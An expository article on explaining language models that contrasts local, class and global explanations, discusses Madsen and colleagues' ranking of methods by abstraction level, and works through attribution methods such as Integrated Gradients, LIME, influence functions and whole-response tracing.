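# Local, class and global explanations of language models, ordered by abstraction level

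## What does it mean to explain a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns probabilities. Explaining one means telling people, in terms they can follow, why it returns those probabilities. This takes work because no programmer writes the model's rules by hand. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers inside the program. There can be many billions of them, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them. Yet a company may need an explanation to answer for a harmful mistake, or to look for likely failures before it puts the model to use.

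People want different things from an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contrasts someone who needs the reasons for one rejected loan application with a scientist who wants to find general patterns in how galaxies form. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model or one aspect of it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining neural networks that process language, adds a third category, the class explanation, which describes how the model treats one of its possible outputs across many inputs. The survey also ranks the methods by how abstract their explanations are.

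### From text to probabilities

The simplest case is a classifier, and most of the methods that Madsen and colleagues cover apply to classifiers. A sentiment classifier takes a film review and divides a total probability of 1 between two labels, positive and negative. The probability of label y for text x is written p(y | x; θ), where θ stands for all the numbers the model learned in training.

The models behind today's chatbots have far more possible outputs than a classifier. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Such a model can also classify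 a review if a user supplies the review, asks for its sentiment and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. But when the model generates text, it produces a new set of probabilities at every step, instead of one set per text as a classifier does, so anyone who asks to have "the output" explained has to say which step they mean.

A token is the unit of text a language model works with, either a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text on the way to its output, so they change with the text. A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but *Large Language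 Models* (2026) points out that gradients with respect to the input are also useful because they show how sensitive a trained model is to changes in its input.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through the last step of the computation with made-up numbers. Its example model has only two activations at the final position of the text, 1.0 and 0.5. The model multiplies them by its output weights to get a score for each of four candidate next tokens: 2.5 for looking up an order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. A real model does the same with far longer lists of activations and candidates.

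Anyone who has the model's files already has a complete description of the model, but it is much too long to help anybody, so every useful explanation leaves things out.

### Three film reviews

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the methods in their survey with a sentiment classifier and three sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews.

| Review | Correct label | Probability of the correct label | Model's prediction |
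|---|---|---|---|
| the year's best and most unpredictable comedy | positive | 0.91 | positive |
| we never feel anything for these characters | negative | 0.95 | negative |
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | negative | 0.18 | positive |

The 0.18 in the last row is the probability of "negative". There are only two labels, so the model gives "positive" 0.82 and misclassifies this review.

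Someone who wants a local explanation of that error might ask which words mattered most, and whether "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling". They might also ask what small change to the sentence would flip the prediction, or which training examples influenced it. For a class explanation, they might ask about a label across many reviews, such as whether the film being a comedy raises the probability of "positive". For a global explanation, they might ask how the model relates words to one another, whether it uses grammar, what general rules would summarise part of its behaviour, or which few reviews would fairly illustrate its behaviour.

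An answer at one level may not hold at another. For example, the word "comedy" could favour the positive label in general but make hardly any difference to the first review, where "best" might be enough by itself to determine the label.

### Scope and abstraction level

Local, class and global explanations differ in scope, which is how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Abstraction level, a separate property, is how much detail an explanation leaves out and how general its vocabulary is.

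A global explanation is not necessarily more abstract than a local one. Madsen and colleagues give the example of printing all of a model's weights. The printout is global because it covers the entire model, but it leaves out nothing and is about as far from abstract as an explanation can get. A more abstract explanation might be a single sentence about the third review, such as "The model treated praise for the film's looks as praise for the film." If true, it explains one prediction and is therefore local, but it uses general notions, such as praise, that appear nowhere in the review.

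An explanation's scope can also change while its vocabulary stays fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026), a framework for testing explanations that use human concepts, checks a local explanation against a concept's effect on the prediction for one text, and a global explanation against the concept's effect across the whole data distribution. If the concept is genre in the film reviews, the local effect is the change in one prediction when a thriller becomes a comedy, and the global effect is the average change over all reviews. The global effect covers more of the model's behaviour but is no more abstract. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) likewise lists scope separately from format, which is whether the explanation uses feature weights or ordinary sentences.

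Explanations that cover more inputs also tend to be more abstract, because describing thousands of inputs in a few lines usually requires general terms. This tendency does not follow from the definitions of scope and abstraction.

### Scope as a region of inputs

An explanation of one prediction must also cover some inputs near the original, because people want to know how the prediction depends on the input. If the explanation only had to match the model on the original input, the rule "always answer 0.82" would be a perfect explanation for the third review, even though it is worthless.

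Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, turn this into a definition. Their own networks predict which recipes a person will prefer, but the definition applies to any model f with a set of possible inputs X. Choose a region A, which can be any non-empty part of X. Choose also a family of candidate models that might be simple enough to understand, such as lists of rules. For each candidate T, let L(T, f, A) measure how badly T reproduces the outputs of f on the region, and let Ω(T) measure how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules. Then T is an explanation of f on A if

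L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε  and  Ω(T) ≤ κ.

Here T′ ranges over all candidates, "inf" is the lowest error that any of them reaches or approaches, ε is a small tolerance, and κ is the most complexity a reader will accept. In words, T imitates the model about as well as any candidate can, and it is simple enough for a reader to accept.

Scope now depends only on the choice of A. For a global explanation, A is X_rel, the set of inputs relevant to the model's task. For a local explanation of the output on an input x*, A is the ball B_r(x*) = {x : d(x, x*) ≤ r}, the set of inputs within distance r of x*.

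In the film example, X_rel could be all film reviews in English. For the local case, suppose that words can only be deleted and that distance is the number of deletions. The third review has five words, so the ball of radius 2 contains 16 texts, made up of the original, five versions with one word missing and ten with two missing. A candidate T could assign a weight to each word and add up the weights of the words that remain. T is a reasonable local explanation if its output is close to the classifier's on those 16 texts and only two or three of its weights are nonzero.

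The idea goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a widely used local method. LIME gives altered copies of the input less weight the further they are from the original, so the neighbourhood has no sharp boundary. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to text-generating models, where a local explanation is a simpler function that closely approximates the model near one prompt.

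The region definition is useful partly because it shows that the radius and the measure of distance are arbitrary choices. No natural boundary separates local explanations from global ones. Cohort explanations fall between the two and cover a chosen group of inputs, such as all reviews of thrillers. Class explanations are harder to place, because "class" may refer to one output of the model or to the group of inputs that share a label.

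The definition compares T only with the other candidates, so if all of them imitate the model badly, the least bad one still meets the definition. Readers should therefore also want to see how large T's error is.

An explanation that works on one region may not work on another. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since the features that matter near one input may not matter overall. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if T stays close to f on every input. But if L is an average over thousands of reviews, T can do very well overall and still fail on all 16 versions of the third review. Some of those versions, such as "but suspense drama", are not sentences any reviewer would write, and they may fall outside X_rel.

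Finally, the definition suits explanations that are themselves small predictive models. A list of influential training reviews doesn't predict anything, so for explanations like this the region is only a helpful way to think about scope.

### Post-hoc and intrinsic methods

The methods described so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after training, without redesigning it. Intrinsic methods instead build a model whose structure partly explains how it works. A small decision tree is the standard example. Among neural networks, Madsen and colleagues mention ones that answer a question by first composing a short program out of named steps, such as "find" and "filter". A person can read the program but may still not know how the network arrived at it.

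According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most explanation techniques for large language models are post-hoc. These techniques are practical because they don't affect the model's performance and an investigator can apply them after something has gone wrong. Intrinsic designs tend to be specific to one task, and they may not be as clear as they are meant to be. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

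The standing objection to post-hoc methods is that the explanation and the model are separate things, and so the explanation may simply be false.

### Faithfulness, human-groundedness and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people may produce a sensible remark about "handsome" and "unfulfilling" whether or not either word influenced the classifier. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers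 rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, each with its own assumptions. One test removes the supposedly important words and measures whether the model's confidence falls.

Human-groundedness is how useful and understandable an explanation is to people. Madsen and colleagues call explanations "human-grounded" when they are useful to people and "functionally-grounded" when they are faithful. They take both terms from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who used them for kinds of evaluation. A human-grounded evaluation was an experiment with people on a simplified task, and a functionally-grounded one used a formal proxy for quality instead of people. Counting the rules in an explanation would be functionally-grounded in this older sense, even though the count doesn't show whether the rules are faithful.

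Simulatability, a more concrete notion, is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, its output and the explanation, and then predict the model's output for an altered input. Lipton's definition is much stricter and requires that a person could work through the model's whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time, which is far from possible for any large language model.

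An explanation can be good in the predictive sense even if the model it describes is not. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This policy is poor, but a user who knows it can predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

Researchers do not quite agree on how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) presents it as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model acting as judge must make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* treats it as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. The second view seems safer, because an explanation can have one property without the other. If the test prompts mentioned no other weapon, the rule about "bomb" might predict every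 refusal even if the model responded to any mention of weapons. The printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the label of a single review.

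## How are explanation methods ordered by abstraction level?

Researchers divided explanations into local and global several years before Madsen and colleagues ranked them by abstraction in 2021. The ranking keeps local and global as its main headings, which causes some of its difficulties.

### Local and global before 2020

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a single prediction, which a doctor needs before acting on a computer's diagnosis, from trust in the model as a whole, which someone needs before deploying it. For the doctor, they proposed an explanation of the prediction. In their example, the model diagnoses flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For the person deciding whether to deploy the model, they proposed a set of such explanations chosen to represent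 the model's behaviour.

Even one explanation can raise doubts about a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. But when they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

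Doshi-Velez and Kim used "global" and "local" to describe what a task requires. This distinction comes first in their list of factors that might determine which tasks need similar explanations. The list also includes how much time the user has and how much the user knows about the subject. They imagined a large table recording how well each explanation method works for each real task. A learning algorithm could then identify the factors that matter, which might or might not include the distinction between global and local.

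*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) provided the definitions that later surveys adopted. A model is globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. It is locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision.

They also wrote the two as formal problems. Let b be a black box, meaning a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, and let D be a dataset. In the "model explanation problem", a method f takes b and D and returns a simpler model c_g that imitates b. A second function, ε_g, then turns the simpler model into a set of explanations E:

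f(b, D) = c_g  and  ε_g(c_g) = E.

In the "outcome explanation problem", the function that produces the explanation also takes a particular input x, and it returns a single explanation e:

f(b, D) = c_l  and  ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e.

If the simpler model is a decision tree that imitates the film-review classifier, the whole tree is a global explanation, and the path one review takes through it is a local one. Guidotti and colleagues judge the imitation by its fidelity, for instance the share of inputs on which the simpler model agrees with the black box, whether or not the black box is right. A tree with perfect fidelity would label "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive, as the classifier does. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) repeats the scheme and calls the two kinds of method global and local explainers.

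In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues described a "black box inspection problem" that local and global explanations did not cover. Its solution is a picture or text that helps people understand how the model works or why some predictions are more likely than others, such as a plot of how the output changes as one input feature changes. They also remarked that the papers they reviewed only implicitly indicated whether a method was global or local, so whoever sorts the papers has to decide.

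### 46 papers out of 50

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) classified the explanations in 46 papers as local and in 4 as global. They searched the titles of papers from four major conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "interpretability" and "transparent". They found 107 papers and kept the 50 that used explanations to show how a model arrives at its result. At least two reviewers classified each paper.

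Of the 50 papers, 14 used post-hoc methods (11 local and 3 global). In the other 36, the prediction process itself produced the explanation. One global paper traced an advertisement's performance to its writing style, and another learned simple rules for negation.

Danilevsky and colleagues did not find the low number of global papers surprising, because they were interested in explanations that justify predictions and excluded work on a model's general behaviour from their survey. They also suggested that researchers rarely advertise decision trees and rule-based models as explainable, although people can understand such models as a whole. A search for "explainable" in titles would miss many papers about them.

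*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018), one of the 50 papers, defines an explanation method as one that explains a model's behaviour on a specific input, which excludes global explanation methods. For example, given the text "great food" and the class "positive", an explanation method assigns a relevance score to each of the two words.

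Others left out global methods for practical reasons. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, argue that local methods apply more widely because understanding the whole logic of a model often requires a special type of model or major changes to an existing one. Later papers still distinguish local from global explanations. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) studies how hard each kind is to compute, and *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) describes local explanations as the most common kind for deep neural networks.

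Local explanations probably did dominate, but by a smaller margin than 46 to 4. Madsen and colleagues describe a vast literature on what neural networks learn about grammar and other properties of language, which they count as global. Most of it would not meet Danilevsky and colleagues' criteria.

### The ten rows

Madsen and colleagues kept the local and global categories, put the class category between them, and divided the three into ten ways of communicating an explanation. Their table orders them by abstraction level, from lowest at the top to highest at the bottom.

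| Scope | Row | Question it answers | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Input features | Which tokens matter most for the prediction? | Highlighted or scored tokens |
| Local | Adversarial examples | What would break the model's prediction? | A reworded text that the model gets wrong |
| Local | Influential examples | Which training examples influenced the prediction? | Training texts with scores |
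| Local | Counterfactuals | What does the model consider a valid opposite example? | A slightly edited text with a different correct label |
| Local | Natural language | How would a generated sentence explain the prediction? | A sentence |
| Class | Concepts | Which concepts, such as film genre, can explain a class? | A measure of a concept's effect |
| Global | Vocabulary | How does the model relate words to each other? | A map or grouping of words |
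| Global | Ensemble | Which examples represent the model? | A few examples with their explanations |
| Global | Linguistic information | What linguistic information does the model use? | Results for properties such as part of speech |
| Global | Rules | Which general rules summarise an aspect of the model? | Short rules |

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals are easy to confuse because both are altered texts that change the model's prediction, but only a counterfactual also changes the correct label. If "best" becomes "worst" in the first film review, the review becomes negative and the model should change its prediction. If "best" becomes "finest", the review is still positive, so a model that now calls it negative has made a mistake.

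The class category has only one row, with only one method described in the survey. The four global rows contain more methods, but these are global in a weaker sense than Guidotti and colleagues meant. For Madsen and colleagues, a global explanation summarises the entire model with regard to one specific aspect. A map showing which words the model treats as similar meets that description, but it doesn't let anyone follow the model's reasoning to every possible outcome. Madsen and colleagues say that nobody is likely to reduce a complex neural network to a simple set of rules, so the methods in the last row explain only one aspect of the network.

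The weaker sense is more useful for language models because hardly any readable explanation of a large network could meet the stricter one. But under the weaker sense, a "global" explanation may leave most of the model unexplained.

### What each method needs to know

The columns of the survey's table rank methods by how much information they use, from least on the left to most on the right. The first five columns contain post-hoc methods and the last contains intrinsic ones.

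| Column | What the method uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for chosen inputs | SHAP, which scores words |
| Dataset | All training and validation examples | LIME, which scores words |
| Gradient | Gradients of the model | Integrated Gradients, which scores words |
| Embeddings | The matrix that holds a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary | Projection, which draws a map of words |
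| White-box | Everything about the model, including all weights and operations | Natural Indirect Effect, which finds the internal parts responsible for a bias |
| Model-specific | A particular model design | Attention, which weights words |

The columns mostly help in working out which methods are available. Someone who can only send texts to a company's model and read its probabilities must use black-box methods, while the company's own staff could use any column that suits the model. The column does not determine the abstraction level. Four of the examples above use quite different information, but they all produce a score or weight for each word, so they are all in the input features row.

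Methods in the first column can still need extra resources. Madsen and colleagues use small letters to mark methods that need, for example, a second model or a supplementary dataset. SEA, a method for finding adversarial examples, uses only the outputs of the model it explains, but it needs another model to write paraphrases.

They call the order of the columns inexact. One reason to agree is that a researcher can have the access needed for one column but not for a column to its left. For example, if a company published all of a model's weights but kept its training data secret, an outside researcher could compute gradients, which are further to the right in the table, but could not search the training data for influential examples.

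### Sorting by message

Danilevsky and colleagues further divided their papers by technique, such as whether a method trains a simpler substitute model. Madsen and colleagues sort methods by what the reader is told. They base this on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reviews research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concludes that people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treat those as the explanation.

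People can select so few causes partly because they usually want a comparison. Miller gives the example of a program that identifies arthropods from pictures. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to answer that the animal has six legs. Six legs alone don't make something a beetle, but the answer can leave out the wings and eyes because the question was only about beetles and spiders. Without the comparison, a full answer would have to list every cause.

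If any explanation that suits people omits nearly everything, readers need to know what kind of information it keeps. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a survey should organise methods by which information they communicate and how.

Sorting by message separates methods that use the same algorithm. HotFlip and MiCE both use gradients to help decide which words to change. But HotFlip looks for a change that keeps the correct label, so it belongs with adversarial examples, while MiCE looks for one that reverses the label and belongs with counterfactuals. Sorting by message also makes comparisons fairer. Madsen and colleagues argue that we should compare explanations of similar type and selectiveness by how well they reflect the model. It would be odd to rate a one-sentence explanation below a full list of word scores merely because it has fewer details.

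Miller's findings support sorting explanations by message better than they support ranking them by abstraction. Miller concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular events, which he also calls local, and only briefly discusses explanations of general relationships, whereas half of the survey's rows go beyond single predictions. Selecting causes is also different from describing them abstractly. For example, an explanation that highlights only the word "best" selects a single cause but belongs in the table's least abstract row.

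According to Madsen and colleagues, explanations at a higher abstraction level are typically easier for people to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less faithfully. They consider this trade-off necessary because explanations are meant to communicate the model to a person. The right level depends on the application and the reader.

### Two orders in one list

Madsen and colleagues describe the order of the table's rows as approximate. They give a printout of all the model's weights as an example of an explanation that does not fit. Its abstraction level would put it at the top, before input features, but it is a global explanation, and the global heading is near the bottom. They leave it out of the table.

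The natural language row has the opposite problem. It comes fifth, above every class and global row, although Madsen and colleagues use natural language as their example of a highly abstract explanation. For the review that begins "the year's best", they invent the explanation "unpredictable comedies are funny", which is about a whole kind of film.

Several global explanations are more concrete than that. In one of the survey's invented rules, replacing "feel" with "empathize" breaks the model's prediction in 4% of cases. The rule covers many reviews, but it is about only two words. An ensemble explanation may consist of a few reviews with their important words highlighted, and it then uses the same vocabulary as an input features explanation.

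The order would change if each row were placed by either the most abstract explanation it allows or a typical one. Under the first criterion, natural language should come last, because a sentence can express anything that a rule can. Under the second, ensembles of highlighted reviews should move up next to input features.

The table groups its rows by scope first, with local rows followed by the class row and then the global rows. Abstraction can only affect the order within each group, so the row numbers indicate abstraction less reliably than the headings indicate scope. Even within the local group, some of the ranking is hard to justify. Adversarial examples, influential examples and counterfactuals are all complete texts, and Madsen and colleagues offer no measure of abstraction that would rank one above another.

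## What does a local explanation tell you?

The five local rows in Madsen and colleagues' table all concern a single prediction, but they support different conclusions about the model.

### Scores from gradients

An attribution is a score saying how much one part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest way to compute one for each word is to take a gradient:

E_i(x, c) = ‖∂p(c | x; θ) / ∂x_i‖

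Here c is the class to explain and x_i is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model. The gradient contains one rate of change for each of those numbers, and the bars denote the gradient's length, which combines these rates into one score. A length cannot be below zero, so a high score for "never" shows that the prediction is sensitive to the word, but not whether the word makes "negative" more or less likely.

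A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a score is f(x) = min(x, 3), which rises with the input x up to 3 and then stays flat. At x = 4 the gradient is 0, because a slight change in x doesn't affect the score. But reducing x to 0 would lower the score from 3 to 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, which is an uninformative input, to the real input:

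A_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

In this formula, f is usually the model's score for the class before softmax, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the line and 0 afterwards. Its average is 3/4, and multiplying by 4 gives an attribution of 3. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of points, so the sum is only approximate.

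An Integrated Gradients score measures how much a word contributes to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline, which the researcher chooses. Madsen and colleagues mention a text made of padding tokens as a possible baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a list of zeros for every token, while Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the end-of-text marker. Nguyen points out that the straight line from the baseline to the input passes through points that don't correspond to any real token.

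Evidence that these scores are faithful is mixed. Madsen and colleagues cite tests in which the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients depended on the task. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* prefers Integrated Gradients to two other methods on film reviews, partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". But that comparison was qualitative and relied on what seemed sensible to a person, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

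### LIME on two words

LIME needs only the model's outputs. To explain a prediction, the program makes copies of the text with some words masked and asks the model for the probability of the class on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) [p(c | z) − (w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i)]² + penalty(w).

For each copy z, z_i is 1 if word i is kept and 0 if it is masked. π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The penalty discourages nonzero weights so that the reader gets a short list of words.

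In this example, only "never" and "feel" can be masked in the review "we never feel anything for these characters". The probabilities for the masked copies are invented.

| "never" | "feel" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.95 |
| masked | kept | 0.40 |
| kept | masked | 0.90 |
| masked | masked | 0.35 |

Without the penalty, the best fit is a baseline of 0.35, plus 0.55 if "never" is present and 0.05 if "feel" is present. This fit reproduces all four probabilities exactly, so the weights π(z) make no difference here.

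The explanation shows that masking "never" in this review lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.55, while masking "feel" lowers it by only 0.05. It doesn't show what would happen if "always" replaced "never", or how the model treats "never" in "a film you will never forget". It also doesn't show that the model understands negation, since a model that simply treated "never" as a bad word could produce the same four numbers.

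The fit is exact only because each word has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Suppose the last probability were 0.80 instead of 0.35. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives "never" a weight of 0.325 and "feel" a weight of −0.175. The negative weight suggests that "feel" counts against the label "negative", although masking it in the full review still lowers the probability of that label. The fit also predicts a probability of about 1.01 for the copy that keeps only "never", which is impossible. A reader who sees only the two weights cannot tell that the fit is poor. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) argues that linear approximations also fail to capture how text-generating models work, and its method adds second derivatives to account for some of what a linear score misses.

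Madsen and colleagues describe work showing that a dishonest model owner can also fool LIME by building a model that behaves acceptably on altered inputs and unethically on real ones. LIME would then describe the acceptable behaviour.

### Other answers about the same prediction

A counterfactual is an edited version of the input that changes the model's prediction. MiCE uses gradients to choose which words to mask, then uses a second language model to fill the gaps with words that suit the opposite label. It repeats this until the prediction changes. In Madsen and colleagues' invented example, the first review becomes "the year's worst and most unpredictable comedy", and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.91 to 0.59. Changing "unpredictable" to "predictable" as well lowers it to 0.04.

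This shows that the two changes together are enough to flip the prediction and that the first alone is not, though other changes might also work. The result also partly depends on which words the second language model tends to produce, since it chose the replacements. The gradients do seem to help, because replacing randomly chosen words led to more edits and less fluent text in the MiCE experiments.

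An influential training example answers a question about the model's history. For the same review, Madsen and colleagues imagine a list that includes "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" with a high positive score. One way to compute such scores, known as influence functions, estimates how the model's error on the review would change if a training example had been absent:

L(x; θ̃) − L(x; θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x̃; θ)

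L is the loss, a measure of error, and n is the number of training examples. θ̃ is the weights the model would have had without the example x̃, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula saves the researcher from retraining the model once for every example. In one test that Madsen and colleagues report, researchers removed the most influential 10% of the training examples and retrained the model. Its performance fell significantly more than when they removed a random 10% or the least influential 10%. This result supports the ranking as a whole, though not necessarily each score. The reader must also work out what mattered about a training review.

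A free-text reason can state the point directly. For the review about the characters, Madsen and colleagues imagine the explanation "it is important to feel for characters". This example illustrates CAGE, a method whose developers paid people to write explanations for the answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a language model to write similar ones. The model being explained contributes only its answer. When the developers withheld that answer, the explanations barely changed, so they may well be plausible without being faithful.

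All of these explanations are local, but each uses more abstract terms than the last. LIME gives weights to particular words in the review. Counterfactuals and training examples are other whole texts, which the reader has to compare with the original. The free-text reason is about what films in general should do.

The usual free-text explanation today is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that it is still unclear whether a model's output is faithful to this reasoning, and researchers have since tried to measure that faithfulness. The model takes the reasoning as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning is more closely connected to the answer than a CAGE sentence is. This use of generated text as input also makes text generators harder to explain with word scores.

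### Why generated text needs many explanations

An attribution method explains one number at a time, but a text generator computes a new probability for every token. If x is the prompt and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the response, then

p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

Each factor has its own gradient, so explaining every token of a 500-token response takes 500 separate explanations. Integrated Gradients with 20 points on each line would need 10,000 gradient calculations. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that methods combining gradients with attention weights also have to run step by step.

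Another difficulty, besides the computation required, is that the response's earlier tokens are also inputs and can receive attribution. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The tokens "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so they may get high scores. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the explanation to identify "black".

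Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying Integrated Gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier answer tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the general instructions before it 10%, and formatting markers 36%. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed on average.

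Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first kind of result for the second. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false statement. An engineer finds that most of the attribution for the false word falls on the summary's preceding words and concludes that the document played no part. But a passage in the document may have led the model to write those preceding words. To check this, the engineer should hold the summary fixed and score only the document.

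### Methods for whole responses

Walker and Ewetz object to the shortcut of scoring the prompt once for each response token, ignoring the scores of earlier response tokens and adding up the rest, because it loses any influence that passes through the response itself. Suppose a prompt contains the words A and B, and the response is C followed by D. C's attribution is 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. D's is 0.1 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.5 to C. Looking only at direct effects, B seems four times as important to D as A does. But C depends mostly on A. If C's 0.5 is divided between A and B according to C's own attribution, A's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 and B's is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the two words are equally important to D.

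Walker and Ewetz do this for every token at once. They set negative scores to zero, rescale each token's scores to add up to 1 and put them in a matrix A. The total influence is then A(I − A)⁻¹. Their method, CAGE, is unrelated to the free-text method of the same name. They call the network of tokens an attribution graph, a term researchers also use for graphs of a model's internal features, which are a different kind of explanation.

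In tests that masked the highest-scoring prompt sentences first, the method did better than simple addition in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main tables, which covered several attribution methods, models and datasets. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets and 16% on a set of mathematics questions. However, the method sets negative scores to zero, which hides any words that made the response less likely.

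The method still needs scores for every response token before it can combine them. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, which processes many output tokens together and runs more than 130 times faster than earlier methods. It can also trace attribution back through the model's written reasoning, and even one such step made the explanations more faithful. *Tokengeist* (2026) similarly traces attribution back through the turns of a conversation.

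Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid the repetition by turning the response into one number, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F(x; y) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The program computes F for the original prompt and again with some words masked, keeping the response the same. It then works backwards through the model to give each masked word a score, and the scores add up to the difference in F. At each operation, it replaces the gradient with the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input. For the earlier function min(x, 3), with x going from 0 to 4, this ratio is 3/4, which Integrated Gradients also gets by averaging. A negative score means that the word made the response less likely.

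Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 1,243 examples, using a model with 8 billion parameters. DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that masks the top-ranked words first. On a sample of 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds, about as long as a one-step version of FlashTrace, which took 12.2. However, DeltaTrace missed much of the evidence in a task that hid several facts in a long text and asked the model for some of them. When the question asked for two facts, the top 10% of tokens in DeltaTrace's ranking contained 67% of the relevant evidence, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. When it asked for eight, the figures were 14% and 8%.

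*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also gives each prompt token one score for the whole response. The score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is put in that token's place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with a different token there.

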